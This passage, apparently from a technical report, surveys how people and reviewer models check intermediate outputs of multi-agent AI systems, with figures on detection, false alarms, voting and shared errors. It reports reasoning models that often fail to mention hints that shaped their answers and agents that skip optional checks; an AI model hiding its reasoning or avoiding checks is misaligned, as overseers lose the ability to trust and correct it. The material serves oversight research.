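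People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The extra time may have helped them find it, but they may have spent part of it repairing the code.

Most of the misses happened even though people had checked the code. People did something beyond running the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of these, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the sample input or asking the agent to look over its own code. They examined a specific risk in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35, but recognised the defect in only 30. They fixed 26 of those defects and repaired two more by reading and editing the code directly.

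A general check can miss a mistake that a more specific one would catch. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

A specific question therefore helps reviewers more than a general request to look something over. For the bridge report, the developer could ask whether the load on page 14 of the inspection record applies to one axle or a whole vehicle. To ask this, the developer has to anticipate the risk, which is easier after seeing a few failures. In the study, people saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of that improvement.

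Vigilance may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just approved several good sections will be less likely to notice the next bad one.

### Checking during the run

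Checking an intermediate output before the next agent uses it can save time, even if the person finds no more errors than they would by checking at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. People confirmed the work either at selected points or only at the end. When they found a mistake, they identified the first wrong step and the agent repeated everything from there.

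Having people check outputs during the run reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. The researchers did not measure what share of the mistakes people noticed.

A simplified version of their model explains this pattern. The shopping agent had eight steps, each of which took 20 seconds and was right 87.5% of the time. By the end of step 3, the chance of a mistake is 33%. Catching it there avoids five wasted steps, or 100 seconds, so a check saves 33 seconds on average and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. By the end of step 7, the chance of a mistake has risen to 61%, but catching it avoids only one wasted step, so the average saving falls to 12 seconds.

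In the bridge report, this is a reason to check first the instructions that all twenty workers will follow, because a mistake there could spoil every section. The engineer can check an individual worker's figure later with little extra work, since a mistake in it spoils only one section.

People may also find slightly more problems when an agent pauses for them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes Pista, a spreadsheet agent that stops after each important change and explains the formula it used. Sixteen people tried both Pista and an agent that made all its changes at once. They identified 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with the other agent. These counts include issues that the software pointed out, and the paper gives no significance test. Task success was similar, at 53% with Pista and 50% with the other agent. One participant who trusted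 Pista more said they felt less need to check thoroughly.

### Earlier experiments with visible steps

Early experiments on showing people the intermediate steps measured benefits other than error detection. In *AI Chains* (2022), Wu, Terry and Cai split writing tasks into a series of model calls, and the user could read and edit each output before the next call. Twenty people used both this system and a single-prompt version. They considered the chain more transparent and easier to control, and they produced better results with it. The researchers did not plant errors and count how many people found, so the study provides little evidence about how well people detect them.

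OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied decomposition to texts too long for a person to check quickly. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised those summaries, repeating until one remained. People judged each summary against the passage or lower-level summaries it came from, so they did not need to have read the book.

OpenAI had people read 40 popular books and rate the final summaries on a seven-point scale. The best models' summaries received a 6, roughly the average for a human-written summary, about 5% of the time, and a 5 about 15% of the time. Many summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. People could supervise the model without reading whole books, but approving the intermediate summaries didn't ensure that the final summary was good.

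In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. They trained two models to recognise good solutions, one using these labels and the other using only final answers. When each chose among many solutions to the same problem, the first picked a correct one 78.2% of the time and the second 72.4%. The two models had different training data, so this comparison was not perfectly fair, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data. These results show that judgements about steps are useful for training, but not that a person finds more errors by reading the steps than by checking the answer.

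### When a piece is cheaper to check than the whole

The mathematics labels were practical to collect because a reader can often tell whether one line of a calculation follows from the last without solving the whole problem. The load limit of a bridge can also be checked against a clear standard, the inspection record. A paragraph on the bridge's condition is harder to judge because two engineers may disagree about which defects to mention, and splitting the report does not resolve that disagreement.

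A piece is also easier to check when the reviewer needs little information from outside it. The fictional town in the CV task was easy to read but hard to recognise as a mistake, because the workflow did not contain the fact needed to spot it. Suppose each bridge worker returns the page from the record with its calculation, and this cuts the review time per figure from twenty minutes to three. Checking all twenty figures then takes one hour instead of six hours and forty minutes.

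People stop reading when an intermediate output is too long. One participant in the study by Wu and colleagues didn't check the final sheet because it had so many entries. But dividing a long text into short pieces doesn't reduce the reading if the reviewer needs most of the other pieces to understand each one. For this reason, Ought's factored cognition proposals required each piece to make sense on its own.

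A short plan can still be difficult to check. If the plan for the bridge report omits a bridge, a reviewer can tell by comparing it with the list of twenty, but to spot a wrong order of repairs, the reviewer needs all twenty load figures and some idea of how much traffic each bridge carries. Some errors, such as contradictions between sections, appear only in the assembled report.

### Reading sixty documents

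If each of the twenty sections has a plan, a draft and a review, the system produces sixty documents. If a plan has 200 words, a draft 1,000 and a review 300, the documents total 30,000 words, 50% more than the 20,000 words in the drafts alone.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a story of about 5,000 words ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. At that speed, reading the sixty documents would take between an hour and a half and three hours. Opening the inspection records and repeating the calculations would take additional time.

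Few people check intermediate outputs. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly reviewed an agent's work afterwards and monitored little during the run. The 17 developers interviewed for *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

A developer can choose the sample deliberately. If an error appears in one of the sixty documents, and a person who reads that document finds it 39% of the time (the rate for silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues), the chance of finding the error is 0.39 times the chance that the sample includes that document.

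| What the person reads | Approximate words | Chance of reading the faulty document | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 documents | 30,000 | 100% | 39% |
| 15 at random | 7,500 | 25% | 10% |
| 15 by risk | 7,500 | 60% | 23% |
| 10 by risk and 5 at random | 7,500 | 55% | 21% |

For the third row, a program selects the fifteen riskiest documents, such as those with a provisional rating, a missing source or disagreement among workers. These are assumed to contain 60% of the errors. The last row combines the ten riskiest documents, assumed to contain half of the errors, with five random documents from the other fifty, assumed to contain a tenth of the remaining errors.

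Sampling by risk works only as well as the rule that picks the documents. If the fifteen selected documents contained just 10% of the errors, the chance of finding a given error would fall to 4%, lower than with random sampling. The mixed sample does slightly worse in the table but lets the developer discover that the rule is poor. Errors in the random documents show what the rule misses, although it may take many reports to collect enough of them.

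In the table, full reading has the highest chance of finding a given error only because the same detection rate is used for every reader. A person who must read sixty documents may skim them. If skimming finds 20% of the errors a reader encounters and careful reading finds 50%, then carefully reading the fifteen risky documents has a 30% chance of finding a given error, and skimming all sixty has a 20% chance. These rates are invented, but a developer can measure the real ones by planting known errors in a test report.

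A random sample is much more likely to include a repeated error than an isolated one. Suppose ten of the twenty drafts contain the same misreading of the load tables. A random sample of five drafts will include at least one of those ten 98% of the time, though the reader still has to recognise the mistake. An error that appears in only one draft would be in the sample 25% of the time.

Every plan is worth reading because plans are short and the drafts depend on them. Reading all twenty takes 12 to 24 minutes, so an engineer with an hour could do it before the workers start writing, then spend the remaining time on the riskiest drafts and their inspection records.

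### Whether the result depends on the piece

People's checking is wasted if the final result doesn't use the output they approved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from a computer search of 58 released runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of the runs, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Checking the agents' outputs would therefore not have helped anyone judge the final answers in those runs.

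More often, an agent has useful information and doesn't act on it. Wang and colleagues used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model made these judgements. But since agents can ignore correct information, a person can't assume that a correct intermediate output will lead to a correct result.

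To test for dependence, a developer can change a worker's load figure from 40 tonnes to 34 and compare the finished sections from several runs with the change and several without it. Let the strength of dependence be

D = P(result changes | altered) − P(result changes | not altered).

If the section contains a different load in nine of ten altered runs and one of ten unaltered runs, D is about 0.8. Small samples can show only large effects. If the alteration made no difference, a change in five of ten altered runs and none of ten unaltered runs would occur about 3% of the time.

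The alteration should be plausible and important enough to affect the result. An assembly agent might reject 4,000 tonnes as implausible but accept 34 tonnes. For a plan, the developer could remove one topic and see whether the finished section still covers it. Changing only the plan's wording would be a poor test, because a good writer should still produce much the same section.

The result may stay the same after a developer alters a worker's figure for several reasons. The assembly agent may have ignored the worker and taken the figure from the inspection record, which was also in its context. It may have noticed that the worker's figure conflicted with the record and corrected it. It may also have received the original figure from a second worker. The developer can rule out the last explanation by altering every worker's copy of the figure, then test the other two by removing the record.

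*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer return to an earlier message between agents, edit it and rerun the system from that point. The paper's user study focused on repairing failed runs, but developers can also use the tool to test whether a successful result depended on a particular message.

Researchers have applied similar tests to the reasoning that a single model writes before it answers. Such reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic shortened a model's reasoning or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and on some the answer seldom changed.

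Radhakrishnan and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then tested whether decomposition helps. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model answered questions from four datasets in several ways, either reasoning through the question in one context or dividing it into subquestions and answering each in a separate context. In tests that altered the reasoning or introduced a bias into the question, using separate contexts produced the most faithful reasoning overall but somewhat reduced accuracy.

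A plausible explanation is that a model that sees only a subquestion cannot adjust its answer to support a conclusion about the main question. The model that writes the final answer also has to rely more on the subanswers, because it didn't work them out itself. But the experiment used one model from 2023 and short questions with known answers. If the final agent can also search the original documents, separate contexts give less assurance that it used the workers' outputs.

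Later work gives more reason to be cautious about reasoning written in a single context. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

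An intermediate output differs from this kind of reasoning because another agent may need it to do its work. A developer can make the receiving agent depend on it more by withholding other sources, but the agent then loses the chance to notice a worker's mistake. For a single value such as the load limit, it is better to have a program insert the approved figure directly into the finished section, so that no agent has to copy it. A plan still needs the alteration test, because no program can guarantee that a writer followed the plan.

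## Having other models check the intermediate outputs

An engineer with an hour cannot read all sixty documents behind the bridge report, but a model can review them all cheaply. In an experiment described below, an automatic review cost less than one cent per run. But a cheap review is of little use if the reviewer passes wrong figures or holds back correct ones.

### Four kinds of reviewer

A scoring reviewer reads an output and returns a grade or a pass-or-fail verdict. Its scores can rank drafts or pick out the ones a person should read first. They cannot establish that a claim in the output is true, for example that a bridge's limit is 40 tonnes, because the reviewer has only judged how convincing the answer looks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a reviewer that scores each step five times on a twenty-level scale. In one test, its progress scores had a correlation of 0.966 with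 the steps' positions in the run, but a step can advance a task and still contain a wrong figure.

A reviewer that rewrites the work itself saves sending it back, but a change does not establish that the original was wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models reconsider their clues in Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue must point a partner to certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so its changes did not show which clues were bad, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A system should keep both versions so that a developer can measure how often the reviewer repairs bad work and how often it harms good work.

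A recomputing reviewer works out the answer again by another method and compares the two results. For a bridge, it might calculate the limit from the design drawings instead of reading it in the inspection record. Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is good evidence only if the two methods are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. Some recomputations check only part of the answer. Substituting x = 8 into x² − 11x + 24 = 0 confirms that 8 is a solution, but doesn't reveal that 3 is another.

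A testing reviewer runs a program or tool on the output. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares coded tests with a model judge on 120 runs of agents operating desktop software. The tests agreed with people's verdicts on 113 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 95. The tests could read the exact state of the application, while the judge had to infer it from screenshots.

An output can pass a check and still have faults that the check doesn't cover. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, checked shell commands before an agent ran them. Checking the syntax and whether the program existed caught only half of the invalid commands, but rejected no valid ones. Also checking each command's options against the program's help text raised the share caught to 95.8%, but the full check rejected 10.0% of valid commands. In *More with Less* (2026), a study of translating scientific code, a stricter review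 by another model found that 117 of 999 outputs had wrongly passed the check built into the translation process. The most common faults were placeholder code (31 cases), numerical errors (28) and skipped verification (25).

Developers should decide for themselves which requirements a program can test. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), every model studied tended to claim that mechanical checks could settle questions that need judgement. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the study had only 24 such questions, all from one credit-assessment agent.

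### Asking the writer to correct itself

The least expensive reviewer to run is the agent that produced the output. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models told to correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback often failed to improve them, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. According to the research review in *AhaPro* (2026), later work found that models correct their reasoning better when told where the error is. Finding the error is therefore a large part of the difficulty.

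More recent models do better, particularly when they can check the answer against explicit conditions. Stav and colleagues tested five models without tools or outside feedback. For two of them, the table shows the share of all answers that changed from wrong to right on the second attempt, then the share that changed from right to wrong.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds | 17.9%, 0.0% | 3.0%, 0.0% |
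| BBEH: hard reasoning, open answers | 9.9%, 6.8% | 1.8%, 0.4% |
| BBEH: hard reasoning, multiple choice | 12.75%, 13.25% | 4.0%, 2.93% |
| HLE: expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0%, 8.5% | 10.56%, 9.32% |

(The Gemini Pro column combines two versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the rest.)

A solution to a SAT problem is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can go through the formula clause by clause. The model has no such procedure for the expert questions, and many of its changes may replace one guess with another. Gemini Pro's gains on both multiple-choice sets were too small to be statistically significant.

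Stav and colleagues did not test long texts or programs. They also did not compare the second attempt with a single attempt allowed the same total number of tokens. A developer can reasonably ask a worker to check its draft against explicit requirements, such as a unit, a source page and a date. A general request to reconsider is more likely to damage work that was already right.

### Detection and false alarms

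A reviewer's detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If a share e of the outputs is wrong, the reviewer correctly rejects e × d of all outputs and wrongly rejects (1 − e) × f.

Suppose 5% of the bridge figures are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of them but also rejects 10% of the right ones. It then correctly rejects 4% of all figures and wrongly rejects 9.5%, so about seven in ten of its rejections are mistakes. Most of its rejections would be correct only if it rejected fewer than 4.2% of the right figures.

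The reviewer still makes the accepted figures more reliable, because only 1.2% of them are wrong. If the system gives every rejected figure to a new worker and reviews the new answer, a report of twenty figures needs about 23 worker runs, and the chance that all twenty are right rises from 36% to 79%. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. A reviewer that rejects the right figure every time would keep the system running until a wrong figure passed.

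If a person handles the rejections instead, the false alarms take up that person's time. Ignoring the small price of the review itself, reviewing pays when

e × d × L > (1 − e) × f × W,

where L is the loss from accepting a wrong figure and W the cost of wrongly rejecting a right one. With the rates above, L must be more than about 2.4 times W. That is easy to justify for a bridge's load limit, but perhaps not for a choice of adjective.

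*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured how often a reviewer rejected failed and correct runs of simulated customer-service tasks. The reviewer used the same base model as the agent, saw at most the last eight messages, and could not open the customer database. On retail tasks, it rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). On airline tasks, it rejected 61% of failed runs and 7 of 17 correct ones (41%).

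In the retail test, 84% of the reviewer's rejections were justified, mainly because 60% of the runs had failed. If the reviewer rejected wrong outputs and correct outputs at the same rates as in that test, but only 5% of outputs were wrong, about 15% of its rejections would be justified. A developer who tests a reviewer on a sample with many planted errors should therefore report the two rates separately and recalculate the share of justified rejections for the error rate expected in use.

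Different kinds of checkers tend to make different errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly reject right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Model judges more often accept wrong answers, though one model accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. The next table applies some measured rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

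| Checker and task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reading recent messages, retail service | 61% | 17% | 30 | 165 |
| Model reading recent messages, airline service | 61% | 41% | 30 | 391 |
| Model judge, mathematics | 66.4% | 16.2% | 33 | 154 |
| Rule with an answer key, mathematics | 100% | 10.4% | 50 | 99 |
| Program checking shell commands | 95.8% | 10.0% | 48 | 95 |

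The checkers were tested on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. But if 5% of outputs were wrong, each checker would reject more right outputs than wrong ones.

### Tests that models write

When no suitable test exists, an agent can write one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write tests for 222 tasks, then ran each test on hidden valid and invalid solutions. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with tests that rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. Every other model's tests were also better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

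In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from tests that rejected everything. For a task about a credit-card application, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless query out of its test's list of permitted operations, so the test rejected all nine valid solutions. Another attempt by the worker would not help in such a case, because the fault is in the test.

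*Veritas* (2026) reports a similar mistake. An agent had to write a test for an airline booking without seeing the airline's baggage policy. Its test required zero free bags and rejected a correct result. A version of the agent that first searched a collection of rules from other tasks found a related baggage rule, required one bag and accepted the result. Both versions ran on the same model, which suggests that a reviewer may benefit more from missing information than from a stronger model.

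Tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. The original tests had accepted many faulty programs.

Before using a test, a developer should run it on a result known to be right and on one known to be wrong. *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark for installing research software, confirmed that each of its 51 tests accepted a separately built installation on a fresh machine. The developer should also try a second correct result in a different form, because a test for the bridge report might accept "40 tonnes" but wrongly reject "40,000 kg".

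### Where to place the reviews

*Sherlock* (2025) reviews selected steps, because reviewing only at the end lets early errors spread and reviewing every step uses too many resources. It also lets the next step start while a review is still running, and undoes that work if the output fails the review. This shortens the wait but wastes the tokens used in any undone step.

A calculation shows how the choice might affect token use. Suppose a bridge section takes five steps of 10,000 tokens each, and a review takes 2,000. Reading the scanned record goes wrong 15% of the time, and each of the other four steps goes wrong 2% of the time. The reviewer catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct work. After a rejection, the system repeats everything the review covered until the work passes.

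| Reviews | Average tokens per section | Sections still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 21.6% |
| After the risky step | 55,100 | 11.2% |
| At the end | 69,400 | 5.8% |
| After every step | 69,300 | 5.5% |

Reviewing only the risky step removes almost half of the errors for about 10% more tokens. The last two rows are close because a rejection at the end uses many tokens, while reviews at every step raise more false alarms. They would differ more if the final reviewer missed errors in a long text. If it caught only 60% of errors, 10.9% of the sections would still be wrong.

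Earlier reviews also help more when a task has more steps. If each of twenty steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, reviewing only at the end uses an average of 448,000 tokens and leaves 28% of the results wrong, while reviewing every step uses 277,000 tokens and leaves 21% wrong.

Reviews use tokens that could instead go to the workers. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model of when splitting helps, counts the reviewer and one retry against the same token budget as the writing. A review then helps only if a reviewed step fails less often than an unreviewed step with the same total number of tokens. Even a reviewer with a high detection rate may not meet this condition.

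Some steps need a review before an agent takes them, regardless of the average cost. In the customer-service test, the reviewer read the conversation after the run, so rejecting the result could not undo a refund or cancellation. Similarly, a reviewer must check the bridge report before an agent publishes it.

### Optional and compulsory checks

Agents that can call a reviewer often don't call one. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems to solve with tools such as calculators and equation solvers. In some runs, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. The researchers compared four policies: no special check, a requirement to reconsider the answer before finishing, the option of asking a fresh copy of the model, and the option of checking with a different mathematical operation.

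The table gives accuracy when the agent received a wrong result, and the loss in percentage points compared with runs without corruption.

| Policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Good results wrongly distrusted, per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special check | 72.4% (28 lost) | 81.5% (19 lost) | Not measured |
| Compulsory reconsideration | 100% (none lost) | 100% (none lost) | 1 of 31 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (17 lost) | 80.0% (20 lost) | 0 of 31 |
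| Optional different method | 79.3% (17 lost) | 84.6% (15 lost) | 0 of 31 |

The agents called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 corrupted runs and the other checking tool in 19 of 55. They also checked some results on their own, for example by repeating a calculation. Under the two optional policies, agents reached the right answer in 76 of the 78 runs where they made any kind of check and in 12 of the 31 where they made none. Agents may have checked mainly when the error was easy to notice, so this gap does not show how much requiring them to use the same tools would help.

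The perfect scores also come from favourable conditions. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and at most one tool call per run went wrong, so an agent that repeated the call received the true value. This happened in 11 of the 55 runs with compulsory reconsideration. By contrast, a worker that reopened a wrongly scanned bridge record would find the same wrong number.

With so few problems, the rate of wrongly distrusting good results is uncertain too. One case in 31 is 3.2%, but the true rate could be as high as 17%. The improvement from compulsory reconsideration was statistically significant for Haiku (p = 0.0078) and just missed the usual threshold for Sonnet (p = 0.0625). Even so, the surrounding program should start the important reviews itself and not leave the decision to the agent.

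### Reviewing the points where agents disagree

When several agents have answered the same question, a reviewer can focus on the points where their reasoning diverges. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AgentAuditor to do this, in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree. At each fork, a model reads the shared steps before it and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.

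In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has twelve slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One agent added the two kinds of slices together, although the pizzas were cut differently. Another counted seven people instead of six. Both mistakes are easier to spot at the step where they first appear than in the final totals.

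Across four mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents, AgentAuditor was right 58.8% to 59.9% of the time. A majority vote was right 56.0% to 56.7% of the time, and a judge that read the complete answers 55.5% to 56.2%. The difference was greatest when most agents were wrong but a minority was right. In those cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the judge and 34.7% for a model that solved the problem again. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97.3% of the time.

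Reviewing also used fewer tokens per question (973) than the judge (1,762) or solving again (2,046). These counts do not include the agents' original work.

Part of the gain came from training. AgentAuditor's model had practised on forks from each benchmark's training questions, where the correct branch was known, and the judge had no such training. A separate experiment on factual questions included an untrained version:

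| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Judge reading complete answers | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% |

Even without training, comparing branches beat the judge by 1.8 and 2.4 percentage points, and training added a similar gain. When the researchers removed or replaced individual parts of the system, accuracy fell if AgentAuditor could no longer keep several branches open after an uncertain choice. Changing how the reasoning was divided into steps made little difference.

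All the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor gained 3.3 to 4.1 points over a vote with the weakest model and 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest. It also cannot find an answer that no agent proposed. No agent had the right answer to 83% of the questions that the vote got wrong on MuSiQue, and 76% on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues note that the auditor has little to compare when the agents' reasoning is nearly identical, which is likely when the agents share a base model.

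### Combining several verdicts

A system with several reviewers needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of errors, reject 10% of correct work and make their mistakes independently. If all three must approve an output, they catch 99.2% of errors but reject 27.1% of correct work. If two rejections are needed to stop an output, they catch 89.6% of errors and reject only 2.8% of correct work. If 5% of outputs are wrong, only the second rule rejects more wrong outputs than correct ones. Either rule would help less if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

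When each reviewer checks a different requirement, an output should have to pass every requirement that applies to it, rather than simply win a vote. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) gives an example in which five reviewers examined a wrong mathematical solution. One had to check unit conversions, found no units in the problem and approved the solution. Another approved it without working through the steps. The other three found the mistake and outvoted them, but the units reviewer's approval had no bearing on whether the mathematics was right.

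Requiring unanimous approval can stop a system if reviewers fail to respond. In *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026), agents searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. Whenever an agent claimed to have a proof, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and all three had to approve. If a reviewer's reply was unreadable or its connection failed, the system recorded a rejection.

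Twelve attempts reached the reviewers. In ten of them, the Claude reviewer returned nothing the system could use, so even a correct proof could not have passed. The runs finished normally, and their records looked the same as if all the reviewers had rejected the mathematics. Rejecting unchecked work is a safe default for one output, but the operator needs to know that no review took place. *VReAct* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for repeated rejections, in which the system declines to answer and names the failed stage once that stage has used up its allowed attempts.

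The other reviewers did prevent some apparent mistakes. Gemini approved three attempts that claimed to solve the open problem, and GPT rejected all three. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert judged these attempts, and Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a different model was necessary or a second review by Gemini would have been enough.

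The reviews caused another problem in the agents' shared memory. The system extracted short mathematical results from both proofs and reviews, and 24 of the 93 results it added came from reviews of rejected attempts. One of them was "Balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The reviewer had written this to correct a faulty argument, but the system stored it as a standalone result. The same could happen if a reviewer of the bridge report wrote that the limit would be 34 tonnes under a worker's mistaken assumption, and the system stored only "34 tonnes".

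Later agents received such results. Of 1,469 answers from the shared memory, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one result taken from a review. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this made later attempts worse. They suggest either leaving reviews out of the memory or labeling each stored result with the argument it was refuting.

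## Estimating and reducing the errors that agents share

Voting and review can remove an error only if at least one agent avoids it. If three workers misread a bridge record in the same way, they vote unanimously for the wrong load, and a reviewer that makes the same mistake approves it. Most of the earlier calculations assumed that agents err independently, so they usually overstate what votes and reviews achieve.

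### Three causes

One cause of shared errors is a shared base model. If a model tends to treat the limit for a single axle as the limit for a whole vehicle, twenty agents running on it will tend to do the same, whatever their roles. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this kind of failure "monoculture collapse".

Agents can also share errors because they share a source or context. If an inspection record still lists a bridge's weight limit as 40 tonnes after it was lowered to 34, the record will mislead workers on any base model. The context also includes the prompt and the messages from other agents. Reid and colleagues call it "conformity bias" when agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

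Some questions are also hard for every model. A smudged digit in a scan raises the error rate of every worker that reads it, even if the workers run on different models and never communicate.

Each cause needs its own remedy. An outdated record has to be replaced with a newer one, since changing the model does not correct it. A newer record does not help, however, if the model confuses axles with vehicles.

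### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when some proposed making critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random inputs.

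The average program failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Some students had made equivalent mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that caused their programs to fail on the same unusual inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

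P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose 90% of the bridge figures are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 41% error rate. The average error rate is still 5%, but two workers are both wrong on 1.7% of the figures, compared with 0.25% if every figure were equally hard.

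The probability that two different methods, A and B, both fail on the same input is E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). A second method therefore helps most if it tends to fail on different inputs from the first. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) applies this account to language-model agents.

### What shared errors do to votes and reviews

Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of error per bridge figure are shared, meaning that every sample gives the same wrong answer on 2% of the figures, and that the remaining errors are independent. The table gives the chance that all twenty figures are right when an answer needs a lead of k votes to win.

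| Lead required, k | All errors independent | 2 of 5 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 95% | 65% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 67% |

More voting cannot raise the second column above 0.98^20, or 67%. MAKER, the million-step system described earlier, avoided this limit because no wrong answer won the vote at any step.

The 67% applies if shared errors affect each bridge separately. If one misreading spoiled all twenty figures in 2% of reports and none in the rest, voting could make 98% of reports entirely right. Beaumaster and Schrater show with an example that shared errors can help or hurt. In it, two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. If the task needs both to be right, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If either belief is enough, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Votes and reviews are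 like the second case, because one agent is meant to make up for another's errors.

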